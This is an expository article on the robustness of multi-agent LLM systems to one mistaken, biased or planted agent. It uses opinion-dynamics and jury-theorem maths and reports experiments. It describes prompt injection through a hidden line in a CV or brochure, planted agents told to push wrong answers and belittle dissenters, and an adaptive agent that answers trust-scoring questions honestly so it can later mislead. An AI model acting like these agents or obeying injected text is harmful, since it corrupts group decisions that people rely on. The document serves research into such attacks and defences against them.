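# Robustness of multi-agent AI systems to a single manipulated or biased agent

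## How groups of AI agents reach decisions, and how one of them can go wrong

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or pass work to one another to produce one result. Each agent is an AI model, today mostly a large language model, that has a role, instructions and often tools, and acts over several steps. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by its planning, tool use and memory between calls. Commercial products already use multi-agent systems. Anthropic, for example, describes how its programming tool, Claude Code, hands parts of a task to "subagents", other copies of the Claude model that work in parallel.

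A group of AI agents is robust to a single agent if it still decides correctly when that agent is mistaken, biased or hostile. People build groups partly for this protection, since several agents can check or outvote one. But errors can spread through the same messages that agents use to correct each other. How far an error spreads depends on which agents read each other's messages, a pattern that engineers call the topology.

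In an invented example, a firm asks five agents to choose between two suppliers and gives them all the same bids, prices and delivery records. Supplier A is the right choice. Four of the agents are benign, meaning they try to do the task correctly, but the fifth is set on supplier B.

### What each agent reads

In a plain vote, each agent reads only the brief and writes "A" or "B", and ordinary code counts the answers. The agent set on B has one vote in five, and no other agent sees its reasons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this topology "independent", meaning that every agent sends text to an aggregator and none sends text to another agent. The aggregation rule, which turns several answers into one, need not be a majority count. Kim and colleagues' aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them. Kaesberg and colleagues tried four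 kinds of ballot, including approval voting, which lets an agent vote for as many answers as it likes. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases because agents often voted for every answer.

In a debate, each agent reads the brief and then what the others wrote, and may revise its answer. Kaesberg and colleagues let their agents see messages from up to two turns back. For a consensus decision, each agent also indicated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended once more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) includes the exact prompts for a game in which agents must settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each round, an agent reads its own current number, its private notes, and a summary that lists every agent's last number with a shortened justification. The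 prompt directs benign agents to "look at what value most agents are proposing" and help the group converge. So some of the conformity in that game (changing an answer because peers hold another, without new evidence) comes from the instructions.

In the supplier debate, four other agents have the argument for B in their input by the second round. If one of them repeats it, the remaining three read it twice in the third round. A cascade starts this way because each agent treats an earlier agent's adoption of the argument as further support for it.

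Agents can also vote at the end of a debate, though studies mean different things by voting. In Kaesberg and colleagues' study, agents exchange messages for three turns before the first ballot. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents debating legal questions, describes voting as a way to keep each agent's reasoning separate until the last step. This difference may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Kaesberg and colleagues judged consensus less open to manipulation by a single agent, and found that plausible answers with a few false details easily fooled voters. Their debates included no hostile agent, however, so their conclusion about manipulation is an untested conjecture. *L-MAD* reports that small models (about 8 billion parameters) did better with voting, because forced consensus led them to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. Models of 30 billion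 parameters or more generally did better with consensus.

The third arrangement is a star, with one agent at the centre as either a judge that sums up or an orchestrator that also hands out the work. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) built the judge version in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five peers read only the question and the answer options. The judge, which they call the representative agent, reads the question, the options and all five opinions in random order, each with an answer and a rationale. In the supplier example, this judge would read four cases for A and one for B. A vote count would ignore the rationales, but a judge weighs them, so a long or confident case for B may count for more than one vote in five. An orchestrator has even more influence, because the other agents read its version of the task.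 If the agent set on B is the orchestrator, its choice of evidence and wording of the options reach the other agents before any of them has answered.

The last arrangement is the pipeline, in which each agent builds on the work of the one before. One agent extracts the facts from the bids, the next compares prices, another checks deliveries, a fourth drafts the recommendation and the fifth signs it off. Each later agent reads what the previous one wrote and may never see the original bids. If the first agent leaves out B's late deliveries, the other four can do their own work correctly and still rely on a false record. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a working system of this type, MetaGPT, which arranges five agents like the staff of a software company and ends with a test engineer.

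Many real systems mix these patterns. Huang and colleagues' "hierarchical" structure has one agent above others that talk to each other, and Kim and colleagues' "hybrid" combines a central orchestrator with some messages between peers.

All of them involve shared context, meaning any text that several agents read before they act. In the supplier vote this is the brief, and in the debate it is the brief and the transcript. It can also be a common memory, a retrieved document or a message board. A slanted brief reaches all five agents even if they never communicate, so a unanimous vote for B may reflect that one slant rather than five independent judgments.

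### Why a model cannot see whom to trust

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the brief and its peers' messages as a single sequence of text, whereas members of a human committee can see who is speaking. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) pointed out early that current models have no formal separation between text to obey and text to process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with databases, where software can guarantee that stored data never runs as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or word fragment, and the model predicts each one from all the text so far. His example is a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve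 it, and the model may comply.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point formally. A model first converts every token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "should" gets the same numbers whether it stands in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's document. Suppose a detector sees one such representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, with both origins equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

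P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of numbers) to 1 (the distributions never overlap). At TV = 0.9 even the best detector errs 5% of the time. For the initial embeddings the overlap is certain, since both kinds of text use the same words. For the model's later layers, where the numbers also reflect position and surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it. Their result excludes perfect separation, and it leaves open how often a real model would confuse the two.

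Developers add markers that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank these sources. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that these labels are too few for agents that also take instructions from other agents. They wrote 853 tasks containing plainly conflicting instructions, each tagged with its rank, with up to 12 ranks in one task. Leading models of early 2026 completed about 40% of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since one missed instruction failed the whole task, but the prompt also told the models which instructions outranked which, and a real group of agents may not have that help.

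A peer's message can also be a claim rather than an instruction, such as "Supplier B has never missed a delivery." A model that ranked every instruction perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe the claim.

### Four kinds of bad agent

The fifth agent may favour B for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may err by accident, for example by misreading A's price. Such an agent has no stake in B, so a peer's correction may well be enough to fix the error. A biased agent tends to favour one answer, such as the better-known brand, without anyone intending harm. The bias recurs across decisions, and other agents built on the same model may share it, which would make it harder to outvote.

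The agent may also be benign but have read something false or manipulative. B's brochure, for example, might contain a hidden line like the one in David C's CV. The attacker then needs access only to a document that one of the agents will open, not to the agents themselves. The agent that reads it passes B's case on in good faith.

A planted agent is one that an attacker or experimenter has made push a wrong answer. It can hide its aim and adapt its arguments to what the other agents write. Ko and colleagues create theirs by covertly instructing a peer to pick an incorrect answer and build a plausible rationale for it. Huang and colleagues use two methods. The first rewrites an agent's profile so that it does its usual job while inserting errors that are hard to notice. The second leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages before the others receive them, by default altering a fifth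 of the lines or sentences in every message. This gives tight control over the error rate, but the result resembles an unreliable agent more than a cunning one, because the corruption doesn't respond to the other agents' objections.

Planted agents also differ in their goals. Ko and colleagues' adversaries aim for a particular wrong answer. Berdoz and colleagues instruct the bad agent to prevent agreement, and it succeeds if the group is still split at the deadline. In the supplier example, the harm would then be no contract at all rather than a contract with B.

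Experiments usually let the attacker control one agent and give it few other powers. Huang and colleagues corrupt one agent at a time and do not tell the others that one of them is corrupted. In all six systems they test, the corrupted agent has a working role such as coder or debater, and a different agent delivers the final output. Berdoz and colleagues let the bad agent claim anything and react to what has happened so far, but it must send everyone the same message, and it cannot forge identities or block other agents' messages. This agent is more restricted than one with a Byzantine fault, the computer science term for a member that may behave arbitrarily and tell different members different things. The theorems about how many faulty members a group can tolerate assume Byzantine faults.

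How easily an attacker can join a group of agents depends on who runs the group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an organisation running all its own agents can trust them because it knows where each one came from. Where agents from anywhere may join, they can be judged only by their behaviour, which is easy to fake. Most experiments fall between these two situations, with a closed group that already contains the attacker.

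### Measuring the damage

Researchers mostly report one or more of three measures. Loss of group accuracy is the drop in the share of correct decisions when a planted agent is present. The flip rate is the share of benign agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one. The third measure is the share of runs that end on the planted answer.

A made-up example shows how these measures relate. Five benign agents work through 100 supplier decisions. They choose A, the correct supplier, in 90, choose B in 6, and miss the deadline in 4. The experimenters then replace one agent with another planted to push for B and repeat the runs. The group now chooses A in 70, chooses B in 22, and misses the deadline in 8. Group accuracy has fallen by 20 points. B is chosen in 22% of runs, but it was chosen in 6% without the planted agent, so that agent accounts for about 16 points. If the four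 benign agents gave 340 correct first answers across the second set of runs and abandoned 68 of them, the flip rate is 20%, from which one should again subtract the rate among benign agents alone. Measuring the flip rate also requires a private answer from each agent before it reads its peers' answers, which a pipeline does not normally produce.

Any of these numbers can mislead unless it is compared with a baseline that has no planted agent. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, only 41.6% of runs reached valid agreement when every agent was benign. Mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might exist cut the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even with none present, so a fair baseline has to keep the same prompt. It should also account for group size. Berdoz and colleagues enlarge the group by adding bad agents to eight benign ones, and larger groups in their game did worse anyway.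 Ko and colleagues keep the number of peers at five and replace benign ones with adversaries, so part of any loss comes from losing benign peers' opinions. Huang and colleagues found cases in which injected errors improved the result, by up to 12.1% in one debate system, which can't be detected without a clean run.

Some published figures have alarming names that don't match what they measure. Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents working independently amplify "trace-level" errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' generated text, of the extra work caused by failed coordination. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

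A single-agent baseline is necessary because the firm could have used one agent instead of a group. Huang and colleagues' groups beat a single agent by about 5 points on average, and one faulty member could erase that lead. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the judge was generally as accurate or slightly more accurate with advice from five benign peers than alone, so the group offered little benefit to offset the risk. The comparison also has to account for the extra work a group can do, so Kim and colleagues gave their single agent proportionally more reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, groups with an orchestrator scored 0.631 on average against 0.349 for the single agent, so they would still be well ahead if a planted agent lowered their score by 0.10. On a planning task, independent groups scored 0.170 against 0.568, far below the single agent even without a planted agent.

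## Mathematical models of one agent's influence on a group

Statisticians, sociologists and economists modelled how opinions spread through groups decades before anyone linked language models together. Researchers now apply two kinds of opinion model to AI agents. Models of opinion dynamics describe a debate in which every member speaks in every round and shifts its opinion towards what it hears. In models of information cascades, members speak once each, in turn, and see what earlier speakers chose. With a few assumptions about the benign agents, researchers can use either kind to calculate how much damage one planted agent can do.

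### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest opinion model in 1974. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, such as its probability that supplier B is the right choice. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers it hears, its own included:

bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

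Suppose the four benign agents start with an opinion of 0, the fifth starts at 1, and every agent gives all five opinions a weight of 1/5. After one round, all five agents hold an opinion of 0.2, and it doesn't change after that. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general result for unequal weights. The group converges on a single opinion if messages can travel from any agent to any other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own view. That opinion is an average of the starting opinions in which central agents, those that others weight heavily, count for more.

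The fifth agent got only a fifth of the influence because it was averaging too, whereas a planted agent keeps its opinion fixed. If it stays at 1, each benign agent moves to 0.8 times its old opinion plus 0.2, which gives 20% belief in B after one round, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the benign agents approach 100%. A smaller weight on the planted agent would slow this down but wouldn't change the final opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to language models: every agreeable agent connected to one that never changes its opinion eventually adopts that opinion, whether or not the stubborn agent is competent or well regarded.

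### Attachment to a first answer

In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a force that pulls agents back. In their model, as *Countering Election Sway* (2025) describes it, each member has a private opinion that stays fixed and an expressed opinion that changes under peer pressure. Abedini and colleagues write the update as

bᵢ(t+1) = γ sᵢ + (1 − γ) α bᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

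where sᵢ is the agent's opinion before any discussion. Stubbornness, γ, is the share of each update that comes from this first opinion. Self-retention, α, is the share of the remainder that comes from the agent's current opinion. Whatever is left goes to its peers, divided by the weights w. Setting γ to 0 brings back DeGroot's model. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), opinions in a connected group of stubborn agents always settle, and each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones. Those final opinions usually differ from one another.

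The supplier debate is simple enough to solve by hand. The benign agents are identical and start at 0, the planted agent stays at 1, and everyone reads everyone. Let w be the weight that each benign agent gives the planted one, so that its benign peers share the remaining 1 − w. Once opinions stop changing, every benign agent holds the same belief b, and the update must return b again:

b = (1 − γ) α b + (1 − γ)(1 − α) [w + (1 − w) b]

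Writing k for (1 − γ)(1 − α)w, the direct pull of the planted agent, turns the right-hand side into (1 − γ)b − kb + k. Moving the terms in b to the left gives

b = k / (γ + k)

The resting belief b therefore depends on the planted agent's pull k relative to the agents' stubbornness γ. With α = 0.5 and equal weights, w is 1/4 in a group of five. If γ = 0.1, then k = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1125 and b = 0.1125/0.2125, or 53%. In a group of ten with the same α and γ, w falls to 1/9 and b to 33%. In the group of five, raising γ to 0.3 lowers b to 23%, and setting γ to 0 raises b to 100%.

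If the agents then vote, a small difference in stubbornness can decide the outcome. Each benign agent votes for B if its belief in B exceeds 50%, which happens when k exceeds γ. In the group of five, the threshold is γ = 1/9, or about 0.11. If γ is slightly below this threshold, all five agents vote for B, and if it is slightly above, all four benign agents vote for A.

In this formula, adding benign agents lowers the resting belief only by reducing w. The drop from 53% to 33% therefore assumes that ten agents divide their attention equally. If the planted agent writes so much or so confidently that its peers still give it a quarter of their attention, the resting belief stays at 53% however many benign agents join.

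In the model, short debates limit the manipulated agent's influence because each round closes only a fraction γ + k of the remaining distance between the benign agents' belief and its resting value. In the group of five with γ = 0.1, this fraction is about 21%, so their belief has reached only 27% after three rounds.

Abedini and colleagues solve the same equations for a star. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a planted agent at the centre, or hub, of a five-agent star leaves the others at 82%. Adding more agents does not reduce this, because the others hear only the hub. A planted agent on the outside, or leaf, has to persuade the hub first, and the benign agents then average 35% in a group of five and 19% in a group of ten. The hub is the strongest position and the leaf the weakest for any group of three or more, provided that the benign agents are equally susceptible and give the planted agent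 the same weight in each arrangement.

### Agents that speak in turn

In a roll call or a pipeline, each agent acts once and the order matters. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both analyse this case. The second paper defines an informational cascade as the point at which it is best for an agent to copy the one before it, whatever its own information indicates. Each agent in the model weighs the evidence correctly but sees only what earlier agents chose, not their reasons.

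Suppose each agent has private evidence about the two suppliers that points to the right one, A, 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence. The first speaker follows its own evidence, and so does the second. If the second speaker's evidence disagrees with the first speaker's choice, the two cancel, and in this version of the model the second speaker breaks the tie by following its own evidence. The first two choices therefore reveal both speakers' private evidence.

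If both speakers choose A, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the third speaker counts two for A against at most one for B and chooses A regardless. Its choice tells the fourth speaker nothing new, so the fourth is in the same position, as is everyone after. Both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and then the group is locked onto the wrong supplier. In the remaining 0.42 of cases the two choices cancel and the third speaker starts afresh. The chance P of a lasting wrong cascade therefore satisfies

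P = 0.09 + 0.42 P, which gives P = 0.09/0.58, about 16%.

Suppose the first speaker is a planted agent that the others take to be honest, and it says B. With probability 0.3, the second speaker's evidence also points to B, and a wrong cascade begins at once. With probability 0.7, the second speaker says A, the two choices cancel, and the usual 16% risk applies. The total risk of a wrong cascade is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%. The risk is the same if the planted agent speaks second. If it speaks third or fourth, the risk drops to about 26%, assuming that a lone dissent does not break a cascade already under way.

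These figures depend heavily on what agents do when the evidence is balanced:

| When the evidence is tied, the speaker | Wrong cascade, all honest | Wrong cascade, first speaker planted |
|---|---|---|
| follows its own evidence | 16% | 41% |
| tosses a coin | 25% | 74% |
| follows the previous speaker | 30% | 100% |

The last row describes a realistic risk for language models, because agents told to help the group converge, like those in Berdoz and colleagues' game, will tend to break ties in favour of their peers.

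Cascades also waste most of what a group knows. A majority vote of 25 independent answers, each 70% accurate, would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whereas in a cascade the twenty-fifth speaker usually adds no information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review co-written by three of the original authors, reports that cascades are inaccurate and fragile in theoretical models. They are fragile because a cascade of any length rests on a net lead of two pieces of evidence. If a group has settled on B and someone publishes an equally reliable piece of evidence for A, the lead falls to one, and the next agent with private evidence for A will answer A.

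Two of the assumptions fit AI agents badly. Assuming that agents see only each other's choices overstates the risk of a wrong run, because AI agents normally pass on their reasons too, which lets a later agent notice that ten endorsements rest on one argument. Assuming that agents have independent evidence understates the risk, because five copies of one AI model reading the same brief have almost no independent evidence, so the honest agents who are supposed to correct a run of wrong choices may share the same mistake.

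### Testing the averaging model on language models

In March 2026, Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on groups with a planted agent. They used six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much smaller Ministral-3-14B. The tasks were 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, a test of choosing the software tool that best fits a user's request. The ToolBench questions listed the tools' names without descriptions.

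Groups had four, six or eight agents, one of them planted. Each agent first answered alone, then read its neighbours' messages and revised its answer over ten rounds. It also reported a probability for each of the five options. The planted agent received a randomly chosen wrong answer and was told to present it as its own view and rebut anyone who disagreed. Its prompt set a target of winning over 60% of its peers and suggested questioning their competence if they resisted.

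Abedini and colleagues fitted the averaging equation afterwards to the probabilities that the agents reported; the agents did no averaging themselves. R², the share of variation in those probabilities that the equation reproduces, ranged from 0.851 for Ministral to 0.982 for Gemini. In a harder test, they fitted the equation only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three. R² was then between 0.766 and 0.968. However, beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also have scored well. They do not report that comparison.

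Their attack success rate is defined similarly to the flip rate. It counts the benign agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, using only questions that every benign agent ends up answering correctly when no planted agent is present. In groups of six, averaged over models, tasks and four settings of the benign agents' character, the rate was 65% with the planted agent at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the planted agent on a leaf. The equations predict this order. With no planted agent, the corresponding rate was between 0 and 14%, depending on the model and task.

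One ToolBench run with Gemini shows how a planted agent can persuade the whole group even from a leaf position. A user wants to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account, and the right tool is "SMS_v2". All five benign agents choose it at first. The planted agent argues that the obvious name is a trap and that the real messaging tool is "petFood". The hub switches to "petFood" in round one, the remaining agents follow in round two, and the group stays unanimous to the end.

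Models differed widely around these averages. When the planted agent was at the hub and the benign agents were prompted to be highly agreeable, it flipped 99–100% of Gemini's answers but only 24–61% of MiniMax's. With medium agreeableness and medium persuasiveness, a planted agent at the hub flipped GPT-OSS in about 15% of cases and Ministral in 74–89%.

For GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS, agreeableness had the opposite of its predicted effect in fully connected groups. In the equations, a more agreeable agent is always easier to capture. But in GPT-5 mini groups with low persuasiveness, highly agreeable agents gave way to the planted agent in 2–3% of cases, compared with 9–28% for moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS showed the same reversal. The reason may be that a very agreeable agent with four correct peers and one wrong one goes along with the four. Following the majority is a different rule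 from averaging, and it protects the group as long as there is only one planted agent. When the planted agent was at the hub and the others heard only from it, high agreeableness was harmful for these two models too.

### Three ways to protect the group

The equations give three ways to reduce a planted agent's influence. Abedini and colleagues tried all of them, and each has a cost.

Adding benign agents reduces the planted agent's share of attention. Going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack success rate, though it helped least when the planted agent was the hub. Each extra agent also costs money to run in every round.

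Making benign agents more stubborn, or slower to change their current view, raises γ or α. Prompts can do this, for example by telling agents to examine a peer's claim before accepting it. In the experiments, making benign agents more persuasive gave the most consistent gains, and making them stubborn as well gave the largest. Ministral barely improved, apparently because the model was too small to keep to its assigned character. But stubborn agents also resist good corrections, so a benign agent that is stubborn and wrong pulls the result towards its mistake just as a planted one would.

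The remaining option is to lower w, the weight that others give the planted agent. Abedini and colleagues did this with trust scores. The system's owner poses some questions with known answers, scores each agent on its answers before discussion, and labels that agent's messages with the resulting trust weight. The prompt instructs the benign agents to rank their peers by trust and to follow the most trusted ones rather than the majority.

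They compared three versions. The warm-up version sets each agent's score to the square of its accuracy on ten initial questions, so an agent that gets eight right receives 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. The sparse version starts every agent's score at 0.5 and adjusts the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. The combined version begins with a warm-up and keeps adjusting the scores afterwards. A "static" planted agent pushes wrong answers from the start, while an "adaptive" one answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts pushing wrong answers. The results below are attack success rates averaged over the three arrangements and both tasks, with a highly persuasive planted agent and moderately stubborn benign ones.

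| Model | Static, no defence | Static, sparse | Static, warm-up | Adaptive, warm-up | Adaptive, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against the static agent, the scores mostly work well, although the sparse version made results worse for MiniMax. This test is fairly easy, because an agent that answers every scored question wrongly soon loses almost all trust. The warm-up defence makes the group more vulnerable to the adaptive agent. GPT-OSS deferred to the planted agent in 9% of cases without any defence and in 95% with the warm-up, because the benign agents were instructed to follow the agent with the highest score, which was now the planted agent.

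The combined version repairs much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse with it than with no defence, partly because trust falls slowly. Under the published update rule, if an agent leaves the warm-up with perfect trust and then errs every time, its trust drops below 0.5 only at the fourth adjustment. One question in five triggers an adjustment, so this takes about 20 questions.

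Abedini and colleagues call their adaptive agent a worst case because it knows exactly when the warm-up takes place. But an agent that almost always answers honestly and lies only about the decision its owner cares about would keep a high score in all three versions, and they leave that attack to future work. The defence also needs a central owner with a stock of solved questions, whereas their threat model describes open systems that no single party controls. They write that the defence preserves the group's ordinary performance, but they report only attack rates for it.

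### How much a good fit proves

Yazici and colleagues had tested DeGroot's model two months earlier and found that it failed on the point most relevant here. They ran groups of 20 agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds on debatable subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. They prompted each agent with a starting stance (for, neutral or against) and a weight to give its own view. A separate model scored every message.

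The agents converged at the speed DeGroot's model predicts. That speed depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, and disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, or about every three rounds for λ₂ = 0.8. But DeGroot's model predicted the consensus itself poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.32, and its predicted stance, out of three, was correct 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups drifted towards the language model's own leaning on the subject, against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

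Abedini and colleagues cite this result and argue that the Friedkin-Johnsen model succeeds where DeGroot's failed because it allows for stubbornness. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, June 2026) tested this and found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model did no better than DeGroot's. The researchers had groups of 30 agents, built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, then fitted eight versions of the equations and compared their predictions on new runs. In the fullest version, an agent's assigned starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of it. Adding a bias that pulled all the agents towards the same opinion, and that depended on the language model and the subject, cut the error in the group's predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

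The two findings may be compatible, because "first opinion" means something different in each experiment. Probine and colleagues assigned stances, so an agent's starting point could differ from its underlying model's own leaning, and the leaning had more influence. Abedini and colleagues let benign agents answer the question themselves, so their starting points largely matched the model's leaning. Later prompts showed each agent its previous answer and a short memory note, but did not repeat its first answer in full. The return toward the first answer that they measure as stubbornness could therefore be the model rereading the question and reaching its usual conclusion. In that case, γ describes the model's confidence on a particular question, and it would be low on the questions where the group most needs protection from a planted agent.

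The wording of the prompts may also account for some of the fit. Abedini and colleagues say they observed the natural behaviour of standard language models, but they instructed highly agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80% when a peer offers any reasoning, and moderately agreeable agents by 30–40% when a peer exposes a real gap. Agents that follow such instructions will move roughly as an averaging equation predicts. The same doubt applies to *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), which reports a close fit for DeepSeek V3 and a poor one for Mistral Large. Agents in its Friedkin-Johnsen runs received a prompt about their initial beliefs that agents in its DeGroot runs did not.

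The equations assume that agents carry opinions from round to round, but a good fit does not show that they do. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) finds signs that language models respond only to the text in their current prompt. If so, self-retention would depend largely on the prompt, and developers might be able to lower α without changing the model by no longer showing agents their earlier answers.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), which builds on Abedini and colleagues' fit, gives another reason to doubt the equation. It points out that a group following the Friedkin-Johnsen model computes a weighted mix of its members' initial beliefs. Such a group could never reach an answer that every member initially gave zero probability, so it could not discover a mistake that all of them had made. The weights also change from question to question, so values fitted on one decision may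 not hold for the next.

The mathematics more reliably shows that having some kind of anchor helps. Suppose a quirk in how a model words or reads messages adds one percentage point to everyone's belief in each round. With γ = 0, the group drifts by a point per round to the end of the scale. With γ = 0.1, it stops after ten points, because the pull back towards the first opinion then cancels the point added in each round. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in groups with no planted agent, using software that tracked each agent's belief as a number outside the model. Easily swayed groups amplified small distortions into a confident wrong consensus, while groups tied to their first opinions absorbed most of them.

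A shared bias can also act as an anchor. If one of an agent's four equally weighted neighbours is planted, Probine and colleagues' equation gives a resting share of the same form, k/(γ + k). Here k is a quarter of the weight on neighbours, and the sum of the weights on bias and starting opinion replaces γ. With their fitted values, the planted agent's share ranges from 0.3% for Llama on gun control to 19% for Gemma on the same subject. None of their agents was planted or unusually insistent, so a real attacker might capture more attention than this assumes. The low figures are also not reassuring where the shared bias is wrong, because the bias would hold the group to the wrong answer and equally limit the influence of a benign agent arguing for the right one.

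## What voting and fault-tolerance theorems guarantee

Opinion models describe how agents change one another's opinions. Theorems about voting and fault tolerance cover the next step, in which a procedure combines the agents' answers into one decision and must tolerate bad answers. The guarantees are exact, but they depend on assumptions, and groups of language models violate several of them.

### One bad vote in five

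Condorcet published the earliest jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Suppose five supplier agents vote without reading each other's answers, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

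10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four agents are right. Now replace one agent with a planted agent that always votes for B. Three of the remaining four must be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 81.9%

One planted vote removes nearly all the benefit of having a group, since a single benign agent would be right 80% of the time. More voters would restore that benefit. With eight benign agents and one planted agent, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

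That calculation assumes that nobody hears the planted agent's reasons. If hearing them lowers the other four agents' accuracy to 60%, the sum becomes

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.3456 + 0.1296 = 47.5%

The group now does slightly worse than a coin toss. The planted agent's vote accounts for 12.3 of the 46.7 points lost, and its persuasion accounts for the other 34.4. Persuasion does more damage than the vote once it lowers the other agents' accuracy from 80% to below about 72.5%, which doesn't require it to be very strong. Adding voters helps less here because the planted agent can persuade them too, and a group of nine would reach only 59.4%.

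The fall to 60% would result if each benign agent copied the planted one a quarter of the time and otherwise used its own judgment, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Jury theorists call a member with this kind of influence an opinion leader. If the leader is always wrong and the others copy it with probability π, a very large group still gets the right answer as long as (1 − π) × 0.8 exceeds one half, so π must be below 37.5%. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the general limit on π as Δp/(Δp + 1), where Δp is the average margin by which voters' own judgment favours the correct option over any other. Here Δp is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which again gives 37.5%. Above that limit, each voter is wrong more often than right, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

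Even below the limit, the guarantee can be weak for groups of a realistic size. In Karge's example, 100 voters choose among five options with a margin of 0.3. In 10% of cases, they copy a leader who is right half the time. The formula guarantees only a 48% chance of a correct result, but this is a lower bound, and the true chance may be much higher.

In practice, some groups of agents vote much less accurately when they see each other's views first. *POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which component of their own system had failed. In one trading system built on DeepSeek, letting the agents read each other's self-assessments before voting raised unanimous votes from 0 to 55% of cases and cut accuracy by 49 percentage points.

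### Why copies of one model are not independent voters

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak can still share evidence, concepts and methods. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* makes this argument about human juries, whose members respond to the same evidence and not directly to the truth. Copies of one language model that read the same brief share their training as well as their evidence.

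Suppose that 87.5% of supplier briefs are clear, and each agent is right on 90% of them. The other 12.5% are misleading, and each agent is right on only 10% of those. Every agent is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority of five is right on 99.1% of the clear briefs and 0.9% of the misleading ones:

0.875 × 0.991 + 0.125 × 0.009 = 86.9%

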